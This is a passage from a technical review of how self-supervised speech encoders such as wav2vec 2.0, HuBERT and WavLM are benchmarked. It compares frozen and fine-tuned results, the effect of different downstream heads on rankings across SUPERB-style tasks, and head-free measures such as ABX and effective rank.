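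The encoder's learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and the head's at 10⁻⁴ (3 × 10⁻⁴ for SLURP). Both rates fell during training, depending on validation results. Using a lower rate for the encoder is a common way to guard against catastrophic forgetting.

Two of the tasks used simple heads. Emotion recognition used the same kind of linear head as in SUPERB. For speaker verification, Wang and colleagues first trained the same kind of head to tell apart the 1,211 training speakers in VoxCeleb1. They then removed the linear layer and compared recordings by the angle between their averaged vectors, testing on 40 new speakers.

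SLURP has about 72,000 recordings and needed a larger head, a recurrent decoder with attention. Attention lets the decoder use information from any part of the recording as it produces its output. The decoder produced the intent and slots one character at a time, keeping the 80 most promising partial answers at each step.

### A reversed ranking in speaker verification

These are the EERs, in percent, for the four encoders without earlier training on transcription:

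| Encoder | Frozen (copied from SUPERB) | Partially fine-tuned | Entirely fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 6.02 | 3.15 | 2.77 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5.65 | 3.85 | 3.42 |
| HuBERT Base | 5.11 | 3.13 | 2.84 |
| HuBERT Large | 5.98 | 3.21 | 2.86 |

In the frozen column, wav2vec 2.0 Base comes last. After entire fine-tuning it comes first. The Spearman correlation puts a number on how far the two orders agree. For each encoder, take the difference d between its two ranks:

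| Encoder | Frozen rank | Fine-tuned rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| HuBERT Large | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n encoders the correlation is 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Taken at face value, this means that encoders ranked higher in the frozen test tended to rank somewhat lower after fine-tuning.

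But a comparison of only four encoders is very weak evidence. Four encoders can be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower. So even if the frozen ranking were unrelated to the fine-tuned one, a correlation that low would occur more than a third of the time.

The result also depends on very small differences in score. The bottom two frozen encoders are only 0.04 points apart, and swapping them would make the correlation 0. The top three fine-tuned encoders are within 0.09 points of each other. With partial fine-tuning, HuBERT Base stays first, wav2vec 2.0 Base comes second and the correlation is 0.2. Yang and colleagues later found that differences between leading encoders on SUPERB's speaker verification task are often not statistically significant.

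The row for wav2vec 2.0 Large, which fell from second place to last, may compare two different checkpoints. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, but the frozen score comes from Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper, which used a version trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. If both descriptions are right, the fine-tuned checkpoint was trained on about a sixtieth as much speech as the frozen one. Without this encoder, the rank correlation across the other three is −0.5 for entire fine-tuning and +0.5 for partial fine-tuning.

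The heads differed too. SUPERB puts an x-vector network with millions of weights on top of a weighted sum of all layers, while Wang and colleagues only average over time at verification. Their design would not be useful with a frozen encoder. Training would change only the linear layer, which the system then discards, so the averaged vector would stay the same. A frozen encoder needs a head that can learn to extract speaker information.

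Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning for Automatic Speaker Verification*, published a fairer test at about the same time. Their head was ECAPA-TDNN, a stronger speaker network than the x-vector, with about six million weights. It took a weighted sum of the encoder's layers as input. They trained the head for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the encoder frozen, then trained head and encoder together for five more. The data were VoxCeleb1 with added noise and reverberation, and the table lists the EERs in percent:

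| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 1.632 | 1.611 |
| HuBERT Large | 1.436 | 1.404 |
| Multilingual wav2vec 2.0 Large | 1.362 | 1.335 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 1.249 | 1.218 |

UniSpeech-SAT is related to HuBERT but has an extra training objective that pulls together the vectors from one recording, which helps it represent the speaker. Fine-tuning lowered each EER by only 0.02 to 0.03 points (0.03 for HuBERT Large) and didn't change the order. Wang and colleagues report an EER for HuBERT Large that is 3.12 points lower than SUPERB's frozen score, a gain about a hundred times as large. Most of that gain must come from something other than unfreezing the encoder.

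With this head, even a smaller frozen encoder, HuBERT Base, had an EER of 2.117% without any added noise, lower than the 2.36% of the best fine-tuned system that Wang and colleagues tested. Part of this advantage may come from scoring, since Chen and colleagues also adjusted each similarity score by comparing the recordings with a set of other speakers.

Fine-tuning mattered more when there was more labelled speech. With VoxCeleb2, which has about 2,360 hours, the multilingual wav2vec 2.0 Large improved from 1.021% to 0.803%, overtaking HuBERT Large, which improved from 0.914% to 0.814%. The other two encoders kept their ranks. Fine-tuning can therefore change a ranking even under matched conditions, though the two encoders that swapped places here were already close.

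### Emotion recognition and the choice of test speakers

IEMOCAP, the emotion dataset, contains acted conversations by ten actors, two per session. The usual four-emotion version has 5,531 clips, about seven hours of audio. It has no official test set, so researchers split the clips in different ways.

*Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) surveys these choices and lists two sets of scores from the study by Wang and colleagues. The first set used a random split, so the test actors also appeared in the training data. The second used eight actors for training, one for validation and one for testing, repeated ten times so that each actor was tested once.

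| Best fine-tuned model | Same actors in training and test | Test actor not in training |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 79.58% | 73.01% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 77.47% | 70.99% |

Both models scored about 6.5 points lower on unfamiliar speakers. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) reports similarly inflated scores for audio systems tested on random splits. With only ten actors, a large encoder can learn how each one sounds when angry or sad, which doesn't help it recognize emotion in other speakers.

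SUPERB also keeps test actors out of the training data, so only the second column is comparable with its frozen score of 67.62% for HuBERT Large. On that comparison, fine-tuning gains 5.4 points, whereas using the random-split score would give a gain of 12. People still cite the random-split score of 79.58% as the study's main result, but comparing it with a SUPERB score attributes to fine-tuning a gain that comes mostly from the split.

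The 5.4-point gain probably also overstates the effect of fine-tuning. SUPERB holds out one session at a time, with both of its actors, and sets aside a fifth of the remaining clips for validation, which leaves about 3,540 for training. Training on eight actors leaves roughly 4,400. Antoniou and colleagues note that testing one actor at a time gives slightly higher scores because there is more training data. One system in their survey scored 69.80% with five folds (rounds of training and testing) and 71.64% with ten. If HuBERT Large gained as much, a third of its improvement would not come from fine-tuning.

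They also reran Wang and colleagues' training recipe from scratch and got 69.61%. They considered this a successful reproduction, although it is 3.4 points below the best published figure. They do not say which encoder they used. If it was HuBERT Large, the gain over the frozen score is only two points.

Fine-tuning changed the order much less on emotion than on speaker verification. These accuracies come from the random split:

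| Encoder | Frozen (copied from SUPERB) | Partially fine-tuned | Entirely fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 63.43% | 77.02% | 75.90% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 65.64% | 77.47% | 77.00% |
| HuBERT Base | 64.92% | 76.60% | 76.53% |
| HuBERT Large | 67.62% | 79.58% | 78.52% |

With partial fine-tuning, the two Base encoders swap places and the other two keep their frozen ranks, giving a rank correlation of 0.8. With entire fine-tuning, the order is the same as in the frozen column. Four encoders are too few to establish either agreement or reversal, because a random order would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

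Partial fine-tuning beat entire fine-tuning on emotion recognition for all seven checkpoints, usually by about a point or less. On speaker verification, entire fine-tuning did better for six of the seven. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. IEMOCAP is small, so training more weights leads to overfitting, while VoxCeleb1 has about 350 hours of speech. With ideal training, entire fine-tuning would never do worse than partial fine-tuning, so its lower emotion scores show that real training can fall short of the ideal.

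### Starting from a transcription model

Fine-tuned scores also depend heavily on the starting weights, as the results for the three checkpoints previously trained on transcription show. After entire fine-tuning on speaker verification, wav2vec 2.0 Base had an equal error rate of 2.77% when it started from the purely self-supervised checkpoint and 4.46% when it started from the transcription one. For the Large version, the rates were 3.42% and 4.27%. A model that transcribes speech can ignore who is talking, and some of the speaker information it discards is evidently hard to recover, even with hundreds of hours of speech labelled by speaker.

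HuBERT Large's EER, by contrast, improved from 2.86% to 2.36%, the best in the study. With entire fine-tuning, its emotion score on the random split hardly changed, from 78.52% to 78.78%, while that of wav2vec 2.0 Large dropped from 77.00% to 73.00%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on transcription loses information about emotion, but their HuBERT results do not fit this. They don't explain the difference, and it is hard to explain from a single HuBERT checkpoint of this kind.

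The fine-tuning recipe also affects the score. Another group had fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for speaker verification on VoxCeleb1 and reached an EER of 3.61%. Both self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints in the later study had lower EERs. The Base checkpoint's was 0.84 points lower, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst of the four encoders.

### The comparison on SLURP

For SLURP, Wang and colleagues trained their decoder on both frozen and fine-tuned encoders, so the two sets of results come from the same data and the same developers. The table shows intent accuracy, and its fine-tuned column gives the better result from partial or entire fine-tuning.

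| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 47.15% | 87.13% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.88% | About 86% |
| HuBERT Base | 68.74% | 87.51% |
| HuBERT Large | 74.42% | 89.38% |

The SLURP results are the study's best evidence for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved slot filling as well as intent classification, raising the F1 score of wav2vec 2.0 Base from 37.66% to 74.73% and that of HuBERT Base from 57.06% to 75.32%. Fine-tuned HuBERT Base also had higher intent accuracy than the best earlier system the study lists, which reached 86.92%. These results favor fine-tuning for anyone building a working system for SLURP.

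A low frozen score may only mean that the head could not extract information the encoder had captured, so it does not establish Wang and colleagues' claim that frozen encoders are "not able to accurately capture semantic information". They built their systems with SpeechBrain (2021), whose code for loading these encoders returns only the last layer. Unless they changed that code, their frozen baseline had no weighted sum of layers, which is a likely reason for the head to have missed the information.

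Using only the last layer would severely handicap wav2vec 2.0. In tests by Yang and colleagues on a simpler set of spoken commands, wav2vec 2.0 Base identified the intent 58.34% of the time from its last layer and 92.35% from the weighted sum, a difference of 34 points. For HuBERT Base the figures were 95.94% and 98.34%, a difference of about two points. The frozen SLURP scores show the same imbalance, with HuBERT Base 22 points ahead.

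Using only the last layer may also explain the 3.88%. Yang and colleagues found that the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large contains little useful information for the tasks they examined. A decoder that receives only this layer may have almost nothing to learn from, and fine-tuning fixes the problem by changing the layer. The jump from 3.88% to 86% is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning adds, since part of it would probably disappear if the decoder on the frozen encoder could use the lower layers.

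The four encoders rank in the same order on intent before and after fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 1.0), even though the frozen test was probably unfair to wav2vec 2.0. However, the gap between the two Base encoders shrinks from 21.6 points when frozen to 0.4 points after fine-tuning. On this task, the choice between them therefore matters a great deal to a developer who has to keep the encoder frozen and can use only its last layer, but hardly matters to one who will fine-tune it.

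## Changing the head on the same frozen encoders (2023)

The 2021 fine-tuning benchmark changed both the encoder's weights and the head, so it could not separate their effects. In 2023, Zaiem and colleagues kept nine encoders frozen and changed only the head. They tested each encoder on seven tasks with SUPERB-style heads, then repeated the tests with different heads. The ranking of the encoders stayed the same on LibriSpeech word recognition but changed on the other six tasks. In a follow-up paper, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) looked into why the rankings changed and argued for larger heads.

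### The heads and their sizes

The nine encoders are the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, the Base+ and Large versions of WavLM, and DistilHuBERT, a compressed HuBERT Base with 23.5 million weights. As in SUPERB, each head received a trained weighted sum of all layers.

Four of the tasks are word recognition. Besides LibriSpeech, Zaiem and colleagues used Buckeye, a set of unscripted English conversations with 9.5 hours of training speech, and the Welsh and Basque parts of Common Voice, with 11 and 15.8 hours. The other tasks are speaker verification on VoxCeleb1, emotion recognition on IEMOCAP, and sorting SLURP's home-assistant requests into 18 scenarios such as "calendar" and "alarm". These are the heads, with their numbers of weights on a Base encoder:

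| Task | SUPERB-style head | Alternative head |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | BLSTM, 39.9 million | Conformer, 11.2 million |
| Buckeye | BLSTM, 39.9 million | ContextNet, 32.4 million |
| Welsh, Basque | BLSTM, 40.3 million | Two-layer dense network, 1.9 million |
| Speaker verification | x-vector, 7.0 million | ECAPA-TDNN, 9.2 million |
| Emotion | Average and linear layer, 3,100 | ECAPA-TDNN, 7.3 million |
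| SLURP scenario | Average and linear layer, 13,800 | BLSTM and linear layer, 42 million |

A Conformer combines attention, which can draw on any part of the recording, with convolutions that pick up local patterns. ContextNet uses convolutions and adds a summary of the whole recording. The dense network converts each vector to letters without using the neighbouring vectors. ECAPA-TDNN runs convolutions over time and then averages the results, using attention to set the weight of each moment. The BLSTM on SLURP processes the vectors in order, which a head that averages them first cannot do.

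The alternative heads are smaller than SUPERB's on all four recognition tasks, about 30% larger for speaker verification, and much larger for emotion and SLURP. So the 2023 experiments mostly compare different kinds of head, with a big increase in size on only those last two tasks.

Before changing anything, Zaiem and colleagues checked that they could reproduce SUPERB. Their scores had a Pearson correlation with the public leaderboard of 0.99 on LibriSpeech and 0.97 on speaker verification. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

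### How far the rankings agree

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the nine encoders, and the winner with each head.

| Task | Correlation | Best with SUPERB-style head | Best with alternative head |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.97 | data2vec Large | data2vec Large |
| Speaker verification | 0.75 | WavLM Large | WavLM Base+ |
| SLURP scenario | 0.66 | WavLM Large | WavLM Large |
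| Welsh | 0.62 | data2vec Large | WavLM Large |
| Buckeye | 0.56 | wav2vec 2.0 Large | WavLM Large |
| Emotion | 0.34 | WavLM Large | HuBERT Base |
| Basque | 0.15 | wav2vec 2.0 Large | WavLM Large |

The paper's Spearman and Pearson correlations for emotion are probably swapped. The published accuracies give a Spearman correlation of 0.22 and a Pearson correlation of 0.34.

The LibriSpeech ranking also stayed stable with a third head. The correlation was 0.98 when ContextNet replaced the BLSTM. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfit to LibriSpeech, because developers pre-trained them on it and tested on it for years. The ranking is also easier to preserve on LibriSpeech because every Large encoder clearly beats its Base version and DistilHuBERT is far behind the rest, with a WER of 13.99% against 6.24% for the next worst.

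With only nine encoders, a single one can change a correlation a lot. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of nine items has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, so the emotion and Basque results look no different from chance. But the Basque figure depends heavily on wav2vec 2.0 Large, which came first with the BLSTM and last with the dense network. Without it, the correlation is 0.64. Five of the other encoders scored between 46.15% and 46.91% with the BLSTM, so their order means little. The dense network also did badly with every encoder, with WERs from 56% to 78%, and few people would choose an encoder based on such poor recognition.

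WavLM Large finished in the top four on all seven tasks with both sets of heads, and in the top three on all of them with the alternative heads. Someone who wants one encoder for all the tasks would pick it either way. The heads matter more when picking an encoder for a single task or judging whether a new training method beats an old one.

### WavLM Large on Buckeye

On Buckeye, changing the head can change the ranking of strong encoders. The table lists WERs in percent, with ranks among the nine in brackets. In the last two columns, a 4-gram language model helps choose the words.

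| Encoder | BLSTM | ContextNet | BLSTM with language model | ContextNet with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 20.72 (1) | 23.92 (2) | 16.11 (2) | 18.68 (2) |
| data2vec Large | 22.63 (2) | 25.26 (3) | 18.63 (3) | 21.50 (3) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 24.87 (3) | 30.04 (5) | 19.48 (4) | 23.04 (5) |
| WavLM Large | 27.31 (4) | 15.61 (1) | 14.27 (1) | 12.10 (1) |
| HuBERT Base | 45.53 (8) | 30.44 (6) | 26.51 (6) | 23.11 (6) |

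WavLM Large ranks fourth with SUPERB's BLSTM head, more than six points behind wav2vec 2.0 Large, but first with ContextNet, by more than eight points. ContextNet is not the better head for every encoder, since all three wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec encoders in the table did worse with it. A developer who had only the BLSTM scores would have rejected WavLM Large, which gave the best recogniser when paired with ContextNet.

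That holds only without a language model. With one, WavLM Large comes first with both heads, and the correlation between the two heads' full rankings rises from 0.56 to 0.92. The language model cut HuBERT Base's WER by 19 points with the BLSTM head, which suggests that the head had recognised many of the sounds but misspelled the words. A head of 40 million weights has little material to learn English spelling from in 9.5 hours of transcribed speech. Much of the apparent instability on Buckeye may therefore come from differences in how well the heads learned to spell.

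### Do small heads reward large encoders?

Zaiem and colleagues suspected that weak heads lead to needlessly large encoders. Earlier work in computer vision had found that replacing linear heads with small non-linear networks changed which encoder settings were best and allowed shorter vectors.

In the paper's own results, the gap between Base and Large encoders depended on the head. On SLURP, the average difference between the two sizes fell from 14.23 percentage points with the linear head to 3.28 with the BLSTM. On emotion, all four Large encoders beat their Base versions with the linear head, but only WavLM Large did with ECAPA-TDNN. Over all seven tasks, the Large version won 25 of 28 comparisons with SUPERB-style heads and 19 of 28 with the alternative heads.

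The most striking case is in speaker verification, where DistilHuBERT with an ECAPA-TDNN head had an EER of 2.85% and WavLM Large with an x-vector head had 2.98%, though WavLM Large has 13 times as many weights. Processing eight recordings took about 249 billion multiply-and-add operations with the DistilHuBERT system and 881 billion with the WavLM Large system. For someone building a product, improving the head was a way to get this accuracy with less computation than using the larger encoder.

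However, this comparison changes the head as well as the encoder. With ECAPA-TDNN on both encoders, WavLM Large is well ahead at 1.77%. Speaker verification also fits the argument less well than it seems to, because two of the four Large encoders had already scored worse than their Base versions with the x-vector head, so the small head did not consistently favour larger encoders. The argument is strongest for emotion and SLURP, where SUPERB averages over time and applies a linear layer, which discards the order of events.

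### Layers and unfamiliar data

The alternative heads also used different layers. For emotion recognition, the linear head put nearly all its layer weight on layers above the ninth. ECAPA-TDNN spread the weight across layers, and with data2vec it relied mostly on the first two. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear head was recognising emotion partly from the words, which upper layers represent well, while ECAPA-TDNN used the sound of the voice.

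To find out how much the choice of layers contributed, they trained each head with its layer weights fixed at the values that one or the other head had learned. These are the average emotion accuracies for four encoders, the Base and Large versions of data2vec and WavLM:

| Head | With the linear head's layer weights | With ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 68.6% | 73.4% |

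Changing the head alone gained one point, changing the layers alone gained nothing, and changing both gained almost six points. WavLM Large dropped from 75.3% to 72.2% when ECAPA-TDNN used the linear head's layers. The lower layers evidently hold information about emotion that a linear head cannot extract after averaging. A frozen test with a linear head will miss this information whatever the layer weights, which limits how much the weighted sum can make up for a simple head.

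A standard defence of small heads is that they generalise better, because a large head can overfit its small labelled dataset. Zaiem and colleagues tested this by running trained systems on datasets they had never seen, with no further training:

| Test | Measure | SUPERB-style head | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, English acted emotion | Accuracy | 46.37% | 49.43% |
| ASVP-ESD, non-English emotion | Accuracy | 20.97% | 32.17% |
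| CN-Celeb, Chinese speech | EER | 19.34% | 17.27% |
| CN-Celeb, with singing | EER | 40.68% | 34.46% |

The larger heads did better on all four, but not well. Guessing among four equally common emotions would give 25%, so on ASVP-ESD the linear heads did no better than guessing and ECAPA-TDNN did only slightly better. The relative advantage in speaker verification was also smaller on Chinese speech, where ECAPA-TDNN cut the average EER by 11%, compared with 46.5% on VoxCeleb1. The results show that a large head need not harm generalisation, but they give little reason to choose one for its generalisation.

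### Frozen encoders with a better head against fine-tuned ones

The ECAPA-TDNN results help to explain the gap between the 2021 fine-tuned EERs and SUPERB's frozen ones. All the figures are EERs on VoxCeleb1, in percent:

| Encoder | Frozen, x-vector head | Frozen, ECAPA-TDNN head | Fine-tuned in 2021, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.29 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| HuBERT Base | 4.50 | 2.40 | 2.84 |
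| HuBERT Large | 5.20 | 3.84 | 2.86 |
| Average | 5.00 | 3.02 | 2.82 |

Frozen HuBERT Base with an ECAPA-TDNN head scored better than its fine-tuned version, and frozen wav2vec 2.0 Base scored about the same as its fine-tuned version. On average, changing the head closed about nine tenths of the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned scores. HuBERT Large was the exception, scoring one point worse when frozen than when fine-tuned.

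The nine tenths is only a rough guide, because the two groups used different training recipes and the scores of Wang and colleagues don't show what fine-tuning achieves with a strong head. Still, the matched ECAPA-TDNN experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, that for speaker verification with this amount of data, most of the apparent loss in performance from freezing came from using a weak head.

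The results on SLURP were similar. Training on top of frozen wav2vec 2.0 Large had failed there in 2021, but in 2023 a linear head on the weighted sum identified 66% of the scenarios and the BLSTM identified 79%. The scores are not directly comparable, because picking one of 18 scenarios is easier than producing the full intent. Still, the encoder's output clearly contained information about the scenario.

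### A large head can do the encoder's work

The obvious reply to the case for larger heads is that a powerful enough head hides the differences between encoders. Zaiem and colleagues ran the necessary control, training the same heads on log mel filterbanks:

| Task | Input | SUPERB-style head | Alternative head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification, EER | Filterbanks | 9.28% | 3.41% |
| | Average of nine encoders | 5.20% | 2.78% |
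| Emotion, accuracy | Filterbanks | 48.5% | 65.7% |
| | Average of nine encoders | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| SLURP scenario, accuracy | Filterbanks | 12.6% | 42.3% |
| | Average of nine encoders | 62.1% | 79.0% |

They conclude that the better scores still depend on the encoders, and the averages support this. But the encoders' lead over filterbanks shrank on all three tasks, from 19 points to 7 on emotion. With ECAPA-TDNN, filterbanks beat data2vec Base (3.75% error) and HuBERT Large (3.84%) at speaker verification. On LibriSpeech, the Conformer had a WER of 8.91% on filterbanks and 14.97% on DistilHuBERT. A benchmark with strong heads would show how good a system one can build, but would be worse at distinguishing encoders.

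Aldeneh, Higuchi and colleagues (2024) made a stronger case against large heads in *Can you Remove the Downstream Model for Speaker Recognition*. They reasoned that ECAPA-TDNN was designed for filterbanks, so its convolutional blocks gather context that a Transformer encoder has already added. They removed those blocks and replaced the attention-weighted average with a plain mean and standard deviation over time, which cut the head from 8 million weights to 199,000, a reduction of 97.51%.

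The small head had lower EERs on all six frozen encoders tested, by 29.93% on average. On filterbanks, the same reduction in head size raised the EER from 8.78% to 10.74%. With HuBERT Base and Large, the small head trained on 60% of the speakers also beat the full ECAPA-TDNN head trained on all of them. The full head's extra capacity therefore hurt performance on these encoders, at least under this training recipe.

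The recipe matters a great deal, as a comparison of the two groups' EERs (in percent) shows:

| Frozen encoder | ECAPA-TDNN, Zaiem and colleagues | ECAPA-TDNN, Aldeneh and colleagues | 199,000-weight head, Aldeneh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 2.82 | 4.63 | 3.19 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.17 | 6.35 | 2.63 |
| HuBERT Base | 2.40 | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| HuBERT Large | 3.84 | 3.14 | 2.34 |
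| WavLM Large | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.56 |

The first two columns use the same dataset, the same type of head and apparently the same checkpoints, yet the EER for wav2vec 2.0 Large doubles from one to the other and the two HuBERT encoders swap ranks. Even with the same type of head, the score depends on learning rates, training length and the number of channels, so a benchmark has to prescribe these or search over them.

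With the small head, every Large encoder in the study beat its Base version, including wav2vec 2.0 Large, which had finished last of the six with the full ECAPA-TDNN. The Large encoders may therefore have done poorly with big heads partly because those heads were hard to train on their longer vectors, in which case the poor results are weak evidence about whether the extra encoder weights are useful. Frozen HuBERT Large with the 199,000-weight head also beat the fine-tuned HuBERT Large of 2021, with 2.34% against 2.86%.

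Aldeneh and colleagues got an EER of 2.03% with WavLM frozen and 0.39% when they trained WavLM and ECAPA-TDNN together. The joint training also used the much larger VoxCeleb2 dataset and artificial noise, so the lower figure shows what an unrestricted system can reach but doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### The benchmark developers' answer

A 2022 check by SUPERB's developers seems to contradict the 2023 results. Tsai and colleagues built versions of their heads with roughly half and twice as many weights for translation, out-of-domain recognition and speech separation, and tested them on filterbanks and four encoders. The ranking hardly changed, though doubling the head made TERA overtake modified CPC on separation, and wav2vec 2.0 Base overtake HuBERT Base on out-of-domain recognition, with WERs of 45.61% and 45.78%. They concluded that the relative performance of encoders doesn't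 depend on the head.

The two findings are compatible. Tsai and colleagues made the same kind of head deeper or wider, so each version processed its input in much the same way, while Zaiem and colleagues replaced a head that averages over time with one that doesn't, or a recurrent network with a convolutional one. The ranking in the 2022 test was also easier to preserve, since WERs on out-of-domain recognition ranged from 63.58% for filterbanks to 46.69% for HuBERT Base. The test's only two strong encoders, wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base, did swap places on that task.

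By 2024, Yang and colleagues, who developed SUPERB, had acknowledged that their results compare encoders only in their specific setting, and they advised against ranking encoders with similar scores. They wrote that testing with several heads or fine-tuning the whole encoder with a linear head would be more thorough, but called both "computationally infeasible" at SUPERB's scale.

### Evaluation without a head

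If every head favours some encoders, an alternative is to evaluate encoders without a head. Zaiem and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, one of which was an ABX test. In this test, A and X are recordings of the same speech sounds and B is a recording of different ones. The encoder makes an error if its vectors for X are closer to those for B than to those for A. On 10,000 triplets from Buckeye, the error rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the WERs from ContextNet. The reported Spearman correlation was 0.48, though the ranks printed in the paper give 0.37.

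The speaker test compares the vectors of two recordings directly and accepts them as the same voice if they are similar enough. Its ranking of the encoders had a correlation of −0.02 with the ranking from the ECAPA-TDNN head. HuBERT Large came first in this test and last with that head. Zaiem and colleagues advise against using direct comparison, and note that the choice of distance measure can reorder encoders, as the choice of head can. Direct comparison is in effect a very weak head, since it works only if recordings with the same label already lie close together.

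Aldeneh and colleagues ran a similar test with the mean and standard deviation of the vectors over time. On VoxCeleb1, WavLM Large had an EER of 23.0%, compared with 40.4% for filterbanks, so pre-training had brought recordings of the same speaker closer together. But with the 199,000-weight head, WavLM Large's EER fell to 1.56%, so head-free scores fall far short of what the encoder can support. Across the six encoders they tested both ways, the head-free ranking correlated at 0.83 with the small head's ranking and 0.37 with the full ECAPA-TDNN's. This is consistent with the idea that a head-free test behaves like a very simple head, but six encoders are too few to establish this.

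A different approach uses no labels at all. Pre-training can go wrong by squeezing all the vectors into a few directions, which leaves less room for distinctions. The effective rank measures how many directions the vectors really use. From a matrix of vectors, one computes the singular values, which describe how far the vectors extend along each main direction, and divides each by their sum to get shares p_i:

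effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

When four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. When the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.2, even though the vectors still span four directions.

Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, trained nine variants of HuBERT Base and saved checkpoints along the way. They reduced each recording to one vector by summing its vectors over time, then compared the effective rank with scores on four tasks. Rank and scores rose together within a given layer, with Kendall correlations (another measure of agreement between rankings) from 0.34 to 0.75. Some of this agreement is expected because both tend to rise during training. The measure failed between layers, as layers 6 and 9 had a higher rank than layer 3 but identified speakers less well. The study also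 used SUPERB's default heads, so it validated the rank against the kind of score that the 2023 studies question.

Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, ran a broader test with heads from Zaiem and colleagues' benchmark. They trained 30 encoders by BEST-RQ, a method that predicts randomly generated sound labels, and varied the batch size and the share of audio hidden. They computed the effective rank over all vectors after 50,000 training steps and compared it with error rates after 200,000 steps:

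| Final test | Correlation of early rank with final error |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, frozen encoder | −0.90 |
| LibriSpeech, fine-tuned encoder | −0.91 |
| Basque, frozen encoder | 0.16 |
| Speaker verification, frozen encoder | 0.32 |

A negative correlation is the desired result here, since it means that a higher rank goes with fewer errors. On LibriSpeech, the rank predicted the outcome almost equally well for frozen and fine-tuned encoders, and far better than the training loss, whose correlation was about −0.3. Developers could therefore save a lot of computing by dropping unpromising encoders a quarter of the way through training. On Basque and speaker verification, the correlation had the wrong sign. Whetten and colleagues explain that the 30 encoders scored very similarly on these tasks, within 2.8 points of WER on Basque, so there was little to predict. The measure thus works where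 rankings are already stable, but it remains unproven on the tasks where a check independent of the head would be most useful.

Developers have begun to use these measures anyway. *S-JEPA* (2026) describes a training method that tracks the effective rank of each of the encoder's layers and uses it to choose which layer to compute training targets from. The developers still evaluated the finished encoder by training heads on its frozen vectors.

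*GSLM2* (2026) shows that head-free and trained tests also disagree on newer encoders. It compares SpidR, SpidR 2.0 and DinoSR on phonemes. Their order on DiscoPhon, a test without newly trained heads, reverses on SUPERB, where DinoSR has the lowest phone error rate at 3.66%, followed by SpidR 2.0 at 4.34% and SpidR at 5.17%. One explanation it offers is that SpidR's training attaches prediction layers partway up the network. These layers may make phonetic information easy to read through SpidR's own pre-trained outputs but harder for a new head to use.

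## The SUPERB authors' check of their own protocol on 33 models (2024)

SUPERB's developers tested most of the other choices in their protocol themselves. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues ran 33 encoders on 15 tasks, the ten from 2021 plus the five from SUPERB-SG. They then checked the weighted sum, the layer weights, the learning rate, the statistical significance of the rankings, and the effect of scarce or noisy data. The encoders range from modified CPC, with 1.8 million parameters, to wav2vec 2.0 Large, with 317 million. Outside groups submitted some of them through the public leaderboard.

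Yang and colleagues kept all 33 encoders frozen, again to save computation. The study therefore compares ways of running a frozen test and has no fine-tuned scores, which they accept would usually be higher.

Sixteen of the encoders beat log mel filterbanks on all 15 tasks, and most of the others failed to beat them on one to three. WavLM Large did best overall. On eight tasks, including word recognition, speaker verification and translation, it came close to or beat the best systems built without self-supervised training, using small heads.

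### The last layer against the weighted sum

The conventional way to test a frozen encoder was to give the head only the last layer. Yang and colleagues compared this with the weighted sum for eight encoders on the five tasks that use linear heads. The weighted sum did better in 34 of the 40 comparisons, and its worst loss was 1.6 points, for TERA on phonemes. The gains were sometimes very large:

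| Task and measure (%) | wav2vec 2.0 Base, last layer | wav2vec 2.0 Base, weighted sum | HuBERT Base, last layer | HuBERT Base, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes, error rate | 28.37 | 5.74 | 6.85 | 5.41 |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 45.62 | 75.18 | 64.84 | 81.42 |
| Emotion, accuracy | 56.93 | 63.43 | 62.94 | 64.92 |
| Words, WER | 9.57 | 6.43 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
| Speaker verification, EER | 9.69 | 6.02 | 7.22 | 5.11 |
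| Diarization, error rate | 7.48 | 6.08 | 6.76 | 5.88 |

The last three rows come from another manuscript of the study, in which Yang and colleagues covered 36 encoders.

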